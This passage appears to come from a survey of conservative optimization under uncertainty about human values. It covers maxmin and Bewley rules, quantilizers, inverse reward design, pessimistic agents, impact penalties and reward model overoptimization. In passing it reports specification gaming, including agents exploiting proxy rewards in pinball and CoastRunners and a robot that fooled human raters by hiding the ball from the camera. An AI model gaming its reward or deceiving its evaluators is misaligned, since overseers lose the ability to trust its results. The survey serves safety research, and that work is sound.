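Demski also doubts that averaging would be safe if a true utility function were in the mixture. If each candidate is only roughly right, their weighted average is also only roughly right, and hard optimization might break it about as badly. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An outcome that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so it beats an outcome with the reverse scores, which averages 0.4. The true function is guaranteed some influence only if its weight exceeds one half. The strange meal shows the opposite problem, in which a model with a weight of only 0.1 determined the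 choice because its ratings had no upper limit.

Demski calls this a worst case and expects the reality to be milder, because plausible candidates have to fit the same evidence and so overlap. Armstrong replied that the result also depends on each function being roughly linear in resources. One example is a robot he describes elsewhere, which can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1 percent probability to being rewarded 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9 percent to being rewarded 1 for each turn on the right. Ignoring travel time, 100 turns on the left have an expected reward of 50.1, while 50 turns on each side have an expected reward of 50. So the robot goes left and stays there, which Armstrong regards as optimal even though it looks like a Goodhart failure.

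If the reward is instead the square root of the number of turns, staying left is worth 5.01 on average and splitting the time is worth 7.07. An AI that maximizes the average then hedges without any pessimism. So whether it respects a minority model depends on how quickly returns diminish according to that model. Demski accepted that some further assumption was necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources.

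### Caution that grows with the number of options

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley defends caution on approximately Bayesian grounds. No real reasoner can do the full Bayesian calculation, so each estimate of an option's utility has an error, and a careful reasoner also estimates the size of that error. Among 40 similar options, about two estimates will be off by two standard deviations or more, and one of those will probably be too high. If the options are close in true value, that option is likely to rank first. Dearnaley proposes subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate before ranking them. For 200,000 options he subtracts five, although the bell curve implies about 4.4.

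He admits the calculation is crude. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but errors often have heavier tails or affect many options at once. Shared errors reduce the effective number of options, as does excluding options too poor for any plausible error to make them win.

Dearnaley uses this to revive the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where the odds are in doubt. He agrees with the usual Bayesian view that the distinction makes no difference when deciding whether to take a single bet. But it matters when a planner compares many options, because doubtful odds produce larger errors and so more options that wrongly look best.

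The two arguments differ when the man has only two meals to choose from. Dearnaley's argument then gives him little reason to avoid the strange one beyond what its probability already implies, but Steiner's meta-preference is still a reason to avoid it. In a search through 200,000 recipes, both are reasons for caution. A powerful optimizer is always doing something like this search, so in practice a believer in true values and a sceptic might build rather similar systems.

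### Choosing by the lowest expected utility

Decision theorists had already worked out what consistent pessimism looks like. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No probabilities for urn B can explain this, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one.

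Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set, a rule called maxmin expected utility. Suppose a woman thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, and for simplicity her utility equals the money she wins. A bet on black from urn B is then worth $40 to her, because there might be only 40 black balls. A bet on red is also worth $40, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

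If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the bet is now worth $50. The corresponding axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, holds that if someone is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out. Its independence axiom requires that mixing two bets with any third bet, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Since she is indifferent between black and red, mixing each equally with black should leave her indifferent between black alone and the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom to cover only third bets whose value doesn't depend on the urn, because mixing with such a bet can't hedge. They prove that a person whose preferences satisfy this weaker axiom, uncertainty aversion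 and some ordinary conditions, such as a complete and transitive ranking, must choose as if ranking bets by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The converse also holds.

Urn B has a real composition, which anyone could check by counting the balls. So people can be consistently pessimistic about a matter of fact, which is evidence against Steiner's claim that uncertainty about a true model would require averaging. Strict Bayesians call the urn preferences irrational. Steiner could agree with them, but his argument would then rely on a disputed view of rationality.

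The theory applies imperfectly to models of a person, because the urn problem has one utility function and uncertain odds, whereas the ten meal models are different utility functions. We can still apply the rule by letting the set contain different ways of weighting the models. If the set contains every possible weighting, the rule gives the worst-case scores in the meal table. If every model must have a weight of at least 5 percent, each meal's score is half its average plus half its worst case, and the strange meal wins with 51.9. The familiar meal wins only if the minimum weight is below about 0.5 percent, so the rule must be very pessimistic to choose it over a meal with a rating of 1,000.

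### Plans that change, and models that decide alone

Maxmin can lead someone to make a plan they will predictably abandon. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, a woman wins $100. Otherwise, she learns only that it is not yellow, then bets on red or black for the same prize.

Before the draw, she plans to bet on black, because that plan wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, while a plan to bet on red might win with as few as 30. Black therefore has the higher minimum expected utility. Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. All 60 of the balls that aren't red might be yellow, in which case black has no chance, whereas red has a chance of at least one in three. Red now has the higher minimum, so she changes her bet. She would have paid a little beforehand to commit herself to black,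 and she would now pay a little to get out of it. Someone with a single prior who updated it as usual would keep to the plan. An AI that chose for her in this way might announce plans that it would later drop, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

Another objection is that one extreme model can determine the choice. The allergy model alone ruled out the mushrooms, which is good if the man still has the allergy and unnecessary if he outgrew it at six. Adding a model to the set can lower an option's worst case but never raise it, so the rule depends heavily on which models count as acceptable. Ignoring the lowest verdict would allow the mushrooms whether or not he still had the allergy.

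Under a worst-case rule, even a moderate model can determine the choice alone. In the example of the retired man whose chores an assistant could do, x hours of help are worth x by model 1 and x − 0.1x² by model 2. Model 2's value is never higher than model 1's, so it is always the worst case. The assistant therefore does five hours of chores, the amount that is best by model 2, and model 1 has no influence.

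### Leaving the status quo only when every model agrees

Gilboa and Schmeidler mention Truman Bewley's 1986 work as a different approach to decisions with several priors. Bewley's rule ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Otherwise the two are unranked, and the person keeps what they have. An AI that applied this rule to models of a person would make a change only if it were an improvement under every acceptable model.

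This rule has an advantage over maxmin. If the AI predicts the results correctly and the set of models stays the same, each change is an improvement by every model, so no series of changes can leave the person worse off by any of them. The rule can also stop the woman with the urn from changing her bet if her plan to bet on black counts as the status quo. She keeps to it because some mixtures favour black and others favour red.

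But the result depends on where the person starts, because Bewley's rule keeps the man on whichever meal he normally eats. He doesn't switch from the familiar meal because the strange one is worse under nine of the models, and he doesn't switch from the strange meal because doing so would be a terrible loss under the tenth.

The same is true of the retired man. If he starts by doing all his own chores, the assistant can take over hours as long as each change is an improvement by both models. In small steps, it would stop at five hours. In one leap, it could go to nine, which is worth 9 by model 1 and 0.9 by model 2, both better than nothing. It could not then go back to five, because that would be a loss by model 1. If the assistant already does all 20 hours, it can't return any of them, even though this arrangement is worth −20 by model 2.

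The status quo is also unclear. If the man's knees are getting worse, he will soon have to give up the garden unless someone helps him. An AI that compares its plans with his life today will count any loss of the garden as a change for the worse. One that compares them with what would happen without its help might count a smaller loss as an improvement. Bewley's rule does not settle which comparison to use.

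Unanimity gets rarer as the number of models grows. Steiner imagines ten thousand or so overlapping models for one person, and a planner that required all of them to agree might never act.

### Putting the verdicts on one scale

Apart from Bewley's rule, all the rules so far compare numbers from different models, even though utility has no natural unit. As Neth notes, if u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The tenth model rates the familiar meal 7 and the strange one 1,000. If we multiply its ratings by 0.005 and add 6.965, the familiar meal still gets 7 and the strange one gets about 12. The rescaled model describes the same preferences, but the strange meal's average falls from 101.8 to 3.0 and the familiar meal wins.

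Choosing by the worst case has the same weakness. If we subtract 1,000 from every rating by one of the other models, that model always gives the lowest rating, so its ratings alone decide the outcome. Bewley's rule avoids the problem because it compares options only by ratings from the same model.

Rescaling every model's ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives each model the same range, but the best choice can then depend on which other options are included. Suppose we add a poisonous meal that all ten models rate −993. For nine models, the ratings now range from −993 to 7, so the familiar meal gets 1 and the strange one 0.995. For the tenth, they range from −993 to 1,000, so the familiar meal gets about 0.50 and the strange one 1. The familiar meal now averages 0.95 and the strange meal 0.9955, so adding a meal that nobody would choose has changed the best choice from the familiar meal to the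 strange one.

Giving the models equal ranges is also a substantive judgement about the person. The strange meal might be a dish the man's mother cooked, which he has not tasted since she died. If only the tenth model takes this into account, its high rating may reflect something important that rescaling removes.

Economists face a similar problem when they compare the welfare of different people. Neth points out that any function that adds up several people's well-being assumes a solution. Comparing models of one person seems a little easier, since the models describe the same life and we can ask that person about the trade-offs. But comparing models that describe the world in different terms remains an open problem.

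A reader of Demski's post suggested borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea for people unsure which moral theory is right. Such people imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. One standard account of bargaining, by the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of gains over what would happen without an agreement. Doubling all of one model's values doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. For the retired man, with no help as the fallback, the product is x × (x − 0.1x²), which is largest at about 6.7 hours.

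| Rule for the retired man | Hours taken over | Value by model 1 | Value by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average, with model 2's units doubled | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Product of gains | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Bewley's rule, starting from no help | Between 5 and 10 | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 0 |

(The last column gives every value in model 2's original units.) Changing the units moves the average by two and a half hours, although neither model's preferences have changed. The product of gains doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a fallback, so it depends on the status quo, as Bewley's rule does. If every possible change is a loss according to one of the models, no bargain is possible and the assistant does nothing.

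## Methods that keep an optimizer where the models agree

A planner that chooses by the worst case or by a bargain needs a list of acceptable models and each model's score for every option. Nobody has such a list for a real person, but designers have records of ordinary behaviour, rewards they have written themselves, and people whom an AI can ask. Several methods use these to keep an optimizer away from options on which acceptable models would probably disagree. Some look for disagreement directly. Others measure how far an option is from ordinary behaviour, which is easier and often, but not always, gives the same answer.

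### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI announced her paper with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A maximizer makes whichever trade has the highest expected profit, however strange. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that the designers trust, such as how often human traders make each trade. It ranks the trades by expected profit and keeps the best ones until together they make up a fraction q of the traders' choices. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by how often the traders make it. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent of the traders' choices, and if q is 1, it copies the traders.

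Let D(a) be the probability that the traders make trade a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Trades below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0, and trades above it have Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the quantilizer spreads all its probability over a fraction q of theirs. (A trade exactly at the cut-off can fall in between.) So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that a trade does and the profit figure leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

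expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

which is 1/q times the traders' own expected harm. Nobody has to know what the harm consists of. If one in a million of the traders' choices would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 crashes it at most once in 10,000 choices.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this bound and another of Taylor's results, that no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer if designers know only the base distribution's average harm. Any strategy that departs from the traders' habits makes some trade more often than they do, and all the harm might come from that trade. A strategy that sometimes makes a trade the traders never make has no guarantee, because the traders' average harm gives no information about that trade.

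Suppose the traders average 10 in profit and 1 in hidden harm per trade, so copying them is worth 9. A quantilizer's expected harm can be up to 1/q times theirs. If the top 10 percent of trades average 25 in profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is worth at least 25 − 10 = 15. If the top 1 percent average 40, the guarantee for q = 0.01 is 40 − 100 = −60. The best guarantee here therefore comes from an intermediate q, but designers can't find it without estimating the harm they failed to specify.

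The bound also requires that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. A quantilizer drops most of what the traders do, and some of the dropped trades might have done a great deal of good that the proxy missed. Whether the requirement holds depends on which model the assistant optimizes. In the example of the retired man whose chores an assistant could take over, model 1, in which chores are only a burden, never scores an outcome lower than model 2, in which he also likes to be useful. The requirement therefore holds if the assistant optimizes model 1 and we judge the outcome by model 2, but not the other way round.

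Quantilization also requires a reason to trust the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for a competent person doing a familiar job, but less so when the harm comes from scale. One household's use of a pesticide may be harmless, but an AI that recommends it to a million households may poison the rivers.

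Repeated use weakens the bound. Suppose human traders sell heavily on one day in ten, independently of what they did before, and ten days of heavy selling in a row would crash the market. The chance that they cause a crash in a given ten-day period is one in ten billion. Now suppose heavy selling has the highest expected profit each day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 sells heavily every day and is certain to cause the crash. On each day it is at most ten times as likely as the traders to make any given trade, but over ten days these factors multiply to ten billion. If the harm done on one day did not depend on the other days, the daily harms would add up to at most ten times the traders' total. Designers can restore the tenfold limit by having the AI choose once among whole ten-day plans, but it then does far less optimizing.

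An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n actions from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest proxy score. No action is then more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Training a system to behave as a quantilizer is harder, and a commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought described it as an open problem.

Carey trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks with poorly chosen rewards. A car was rewarded for its distance to the right, so a maximizer kept it on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finish line. A hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer made it fall over. In a pinball game, the maximizer scored indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as unwanted. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of human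 play, did better than the maximizers by the intended standard in all three tasks.

Quantilizers compared less favorably with imitating all the recordings. The robot improved substantially with q = 0.01, which means imitating about 38 of 3,835 recordings. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation. One of those tasks was pinball, the only one that satisfied the conditions of the theorem, but the theorem applies to exact quantilizers and these were learned approximations.

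A quantilizer contains no models of the person, so it can only respond to how unusual an action is. Suppose its base distribution is what other households ask assistants to do, and a fifth of them hand over all their chores. Taking over all 20 hours of the retired man's chores is then ordinary, so a quantilizer may well do it, even though the two models of him completely disagree about it. It would also never offer him a newly invented kneeling stool that both models favour, because no household has one yet.

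### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that maximizes the reward may drive straight through it.

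Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes she chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment she had in mind, so a candidate for her true reward is plausible if that behaviour scores well under it. If the true reward is w, the probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the value, under w, of the behaviour the written reward would produce in the training environment. A larger β means she is better at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each candidate from the reward she wrote.

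The training environment has no lava, so a candidate that penalizes lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that rewards it, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The robot does learn about grass, because a candidate that rewards grass more than dirt would explain her choice badly.

The robot then samples some candidates and picks the route whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the sampled candidates all value a square of dirt at −1, but value a square of lava at −10, 0 and 10. The short route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses eight squares of dirt.

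| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The average reward favours the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over the candidate rewards is the same as planning with a single average reward, which discards the uncertainty the robot has computed. They assume that a true reward exists and still plan for the worst case, a combination that would be a mistake by Steiner's argument about the ten meal models.

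The method also helps when two signs of the same thing stop agreeing. In another test, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the new environment, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward used one sensor, but a reward using the other would have produced the same behaviour in training. Planning for the worst case led the robot to the square that both sensors identified as the target. Scoring points and finishing the race in CoastRunners similarly went together until the agent found the lagoon.

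In simulations on small maps with 5 percent lava, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the task harder by giving the robot 50 numbers describing each square and no label for lava. The method worked about as well when the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. It worked much worse when software first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the software was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

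If the true reward is among the sampled candidates, the method guarantees only that the chosen route is at least as good as its worst-case score. The prior therefore has to give some weight to a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, and note that if the features were only the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants.

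The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. If we score every action relative to action B, then B scores zero under every candidate, and the robot chooses another action over B only if that action scores higher under every candidate. This makes B the status quo in Bewley's rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting the starting position to zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Comparing routes with typical behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the new maps were very similar to the training maps.

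They also found it safer to take the worst case separately for each square than for a whole route. With a whole-route minimum, one sampled candidate has to penalize every dangerous kind of terrain. With a minimum for each square, it is enough for one candidate to penalize lava and another to penalize quicksand. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists both as ways to compute a cautious policy. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. It estimates how uncertain each terrain's weight is and uses those estimates to build one cautious reward, so the robot does not have to plan with many rewards.

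Of the methods here, inverse reward design comes closest to comparing models of a person, since its candidates are rival accounts of what Alice wants. An unfamiliar layout of grass and dirt does not make the robot cautious as long as the candidates agree about grass and dirt. But the robot would avoid lava whether or not lava is bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid a giant pot of gold too. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions. The candidates can disagree about a feature only if they include it, so a method like this would have missed the daughter who comes on Saturdays to help the retired man in his garden.

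### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is uncertain about the whole world and can turn to a person for help. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It starts with a list of world-models that each predict the next observation and reward from the history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β for Alice's skill) sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent takes world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.

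Suppose an assistant looks after the retired man's garden and he rates its work. The assistant has four world-models, with probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. Weeding by hand has an expected reward of 0.6 under all of them. Using a new weedkiller has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, in which it kills the roses. If β is 0.85, the assistant considers only the first two models and uses the weedkiller. If β is 0.95, it considers the third as well and weeds by hand.

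An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, who chooses the next action. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward it would expect if the mentor took over in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, and always defers if its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the draw gives 0.8 for letting the man do the gardening, and the assistant's own worst-case value is 0.6. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the assistant has a 10 percent chance of deferring.

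Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that for any event in a class the designers choose, some β makes it as likely as the designers want that the agent will never be the first to cause that event. The designers don't have to be able to describe the event.

The proofs assume that the true world is among the world-models and the mentor's true behaviour is among the mentor-models. Cohen and Hutter make this easier to accept by allowing enormous lists of models, but computing with them is not feasible. They hope that practical approximations will keep the main properties. The value of β also depends on the event, so designers still have to guess how much pessimism is enough. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism, which plans for the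 worst possible result of everything, did more harm than good. In his forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen expects that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and he questions how useful it would be once it was pessimistic enough.

The mentor shows the agent a decent way to behave, and the agent's pessimism provides the safety. Cohen and Hutter worry that a supervisor with a veto may fail to recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust that person never to cause it by accident. For example, a nurse might never accidentally mix two particular drugs, but miss the danger in a plan that produces the same mixture in twenty harmless-looking steps.

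The models that disagree here are models of the world, which have to predict the reward signal correctly. Suppose the man who wants bacon and also wants to stay slim gives every breakfast with bacon a high rating. The world-models then agree that bacon will be rated highly, and serving it has plenty of precedent, so the agent serves it every day, although two acceptable models of him disagree about whether it should. Nearly everyone would welcome the first cure for a disease, according to nearly every model of them, but the cure would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor.

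### Limiting side effects and distance from a reference policy

Designers can also let an AI optimize its proxy but penalize it for changing the world. Suppose it scores each action by U − λd, where U is the proxy, d measures how much the action changes the world compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Doing nothing scores zero, so the AI acts only if U is at least λd, which means d is never more than U/λ.

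Suppose the retired man's assistant scores one point for each hour of gardening it saves him, minus a penalty for each plant it removes. Weeding saves 3 hours and removes 10 plants, while paving over the garden saves 5 hours and removes 200. With a penalty of 0.05 per plant, weeding scores 2.5 and paving scores −5. With a penalty of 0.005, weeding scores 2.95 and paving scores 4, so the assistant paves over the garden. The guarantee also covers only the change that d measures. If d counts plants in the man's garden, a weedkiller that spares his flowers but poisons the neighbour's pond adds no penalty for the pond.

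*Correlated Proxies* (2024) limits how far an optimizer can move from a base policy, a way of behaving that designers already accept. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the situations and actions that arise under this policy. It measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ², calculated by squaring the change in how often each action occurs in each situation, dividing by the original frequency and adding up the results.

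If both rewards are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy at distance χ² from the base policy can raise the average of a standardized score by at most √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to its proxy score. Keeping χ² small therefore limits harm, because a policy with a proxy score of G has a true score of at least (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

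We can apply this to quantilizers, for which χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| Fraction kept (q) | χ² | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

The guaranteed minimum true score rises as the quantilizer narrows its choice to about a fifth of the actions, then falls if it narrows further. Keeping the top 1 percent would give a true score of about 2.4 if the ordinary relationship between the proxy and true scores continued to hold. The derivation doesn't require the second reward to be the true one, so the guarantee holds for every acceptable model of a person if each has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the proxy on ordinary behaviour.

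Developers who train language models on human ratings usually limit another measure of distance, the KL divergence, which penalizes rare actions much less. Suppose a policy takes an action one time in a hundred, and the base policy took it one time in a million. This raises the chi-squared divergence by about 100 but the KL divergence by only about 0.08. If that action is very harmful, a limit on KL divergence gives little protection.

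Karwowski and colleagues study when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the faces, turning further from that direction. A reward keeps rising as long as the policy moves at less than 90 degrees to that reward's direction. So if the directions of all the acceptable models are within 30 degrees of the proxy's, the reward under every model rises while the policy moves at less than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction. After that, the reward under one of them may begin to fall.

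Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations that paired true rewards with proxies at various angles, and the decline in true reward that Goodhart's law predicts occurred in 19.3 percent of experiments. They prove that a suitable stopping rule avoids this decline. The rule accounts for disagreement between the rewards by requiring designers to state the largest angle that might separate them. If designers underestimate that angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

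A penalty on change or distance doesn't measure whether acceptable models of a person agree. Suppose the base policy is what the heroin user does every day. An AI that buys his heroin for him is at distance zero from it, although acceptable models of him disagree about the purchase as sharply as they can. Carrying him out of a burning house is far from both his routine and doing nothing, but every acceptable model favours it.

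### Steiner's four tests

Steiner wants a method to respond to a broad range of human values, let people express meta-preferences, be cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar situations, and avoid obvious harm. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he applies these tests to three approaches. Expensive supervision means checking an AI's work so thoroughly that faking a good result takes more effort than producing one. Avoiding large effects includes limits on side effects and on gaining power, as well as mild optimization such as quantilizing. Imitating human reasoning means copying how people think, not only what they do.

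| Test | Expensive supervision | Avoiding large effects | Imitating human reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of values | Good, but limited if people only judge proposed plans | Little help | Good |
| Meta-preferences | Unclear | Only within a narrow range | A restricted but important set |
| Caution in unfamiliar situations | Usually | Yes | By imitating human judgement |
| No obvious harm | Very good while people understand the AI's actions | Little help in familiar situations | Better than people |

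The dolphin trainers could have used expensive supervision by inspecting the whole pool before handing out any fish. Steiner thinks this approach works, though slowly, until people no longer understand what the AI is doing, and then fails dramatically. In an experiment he mentions, people rated a robot that was learning to pick up a ball. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked to them like picking it up. Interpretability tools, which help researchers see what goes on inside an AI, might extend people's understanding. But what makes an explanation good depends on how people want things explained, so building the tools raises many of the same problems as value learning.

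Designers might combine a method that avoids large effects with one that avoids obvious harm. Steiner thinks meta-preferences make this harder, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI operates. For example, people can easily understand and adjust the strength of an impact penalty, but this doesn't alter which aspects of a change the penalty measures.

Steiner rates imitating human reasoning quite highly, assuming someone could do it. His main worry is that an AI that thinks much like a person may not be capable enough to compete with other AIs, and that pushing it to be more capable might produce behaviour that no longer reflects human values. Someone also has to decide what counts as better reasoning, which again depends on meta-preferences.

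He is willing to keep an AI out of strange situations because he thinks the idea of human preferences stops making sense there. He does not think those situations hide some wonderful outcome that people can't yet describe. A reader answered that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, since the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. An AI that avoided everything unfamiliar could not invent them, so it would need to distinguish new situations where people's preferences are still clear from those where they aren't.

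### Caution where concepts splinter

Armstrong argues that designers have no good way to decide how cautious to make methods such as quantilizing and Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, which they control through the parameters q and β. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly picks mediocre actions, and if it is too small, every action it keeps may score well only by exploiting flaws in the proxy. The right value depends on how the harmful actions are distributed, which the designers don't know.

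He proposes that an AI should become cautious when its reward splinters, and more cautious the more the natural ways of extending that reward disagree. The factory robot that earns points for red objects could carry on if some cubes were reddish purple, but it should leave a furry red cube alone or ask. Asking helps only if the person has an answer, and the Croatian communist in 1985 may not have had one.

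Armstrong acknowledges that this is close to inverse reward design, but he puts more emphasis on uncertain features. The designer may have meant exactly what she wrote about red objects, but she wrote it in a world where nobody had needed to define "red object".

Armstrong adds that the robot should check for splintering by comparing each new situation with its original training, not with its latest understanding of the reward. Suppose the robot trains in a factory where every red object is a cube, and at first it tracks only colour. When it moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, counting red objects is the natural way to extend its reward. If it later learns to recognize shapes and checks only against this extended reward, it finds no ambiguity, because the reward is already about colour. But the original reward could equally have been about shape, and the robot has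 settled that question without asking anyone.

Armstrong's proposal responds to disagreement and not merely to novelty, but it can miss disagreement that involves features the robot does not track. For example, the cube that the factory manager keeps in a glass case to show visitors is red and smooth, so every way of counting agrees that the robot should collect it, even though the manager presumably wants it left there. Armstrong's definition also leaves designers to choose how simple an extension must be to count as natural and how large a difference counts as a disagreement. These thresholds at least concern what the reward means, not only how unusual an action is.

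## What experiments with several reward models show

Researchers have tested the methods above mostly on games and small simulated tasks. A group of reward models is the closest laboratory equivalent to a set of acceptable models of a person. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use it to train a language model to write answers that score highly. Reward models trained on the same human ratings differ slightly in their predictions of what the raters like.

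### A large model in place of people

To detect overoptimization, researchers need a standard other than the reward model they are optimizing. Using human judgments as that standard would take a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

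They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system returns whichever of a language model's n answers has the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the original and the optimized behaviour, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

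best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

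They relate the two coefficients to Garrabrant's mechanisms. The proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the start, which they attribute to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved noise can't make the gold score fall. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

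Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

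### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They show that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

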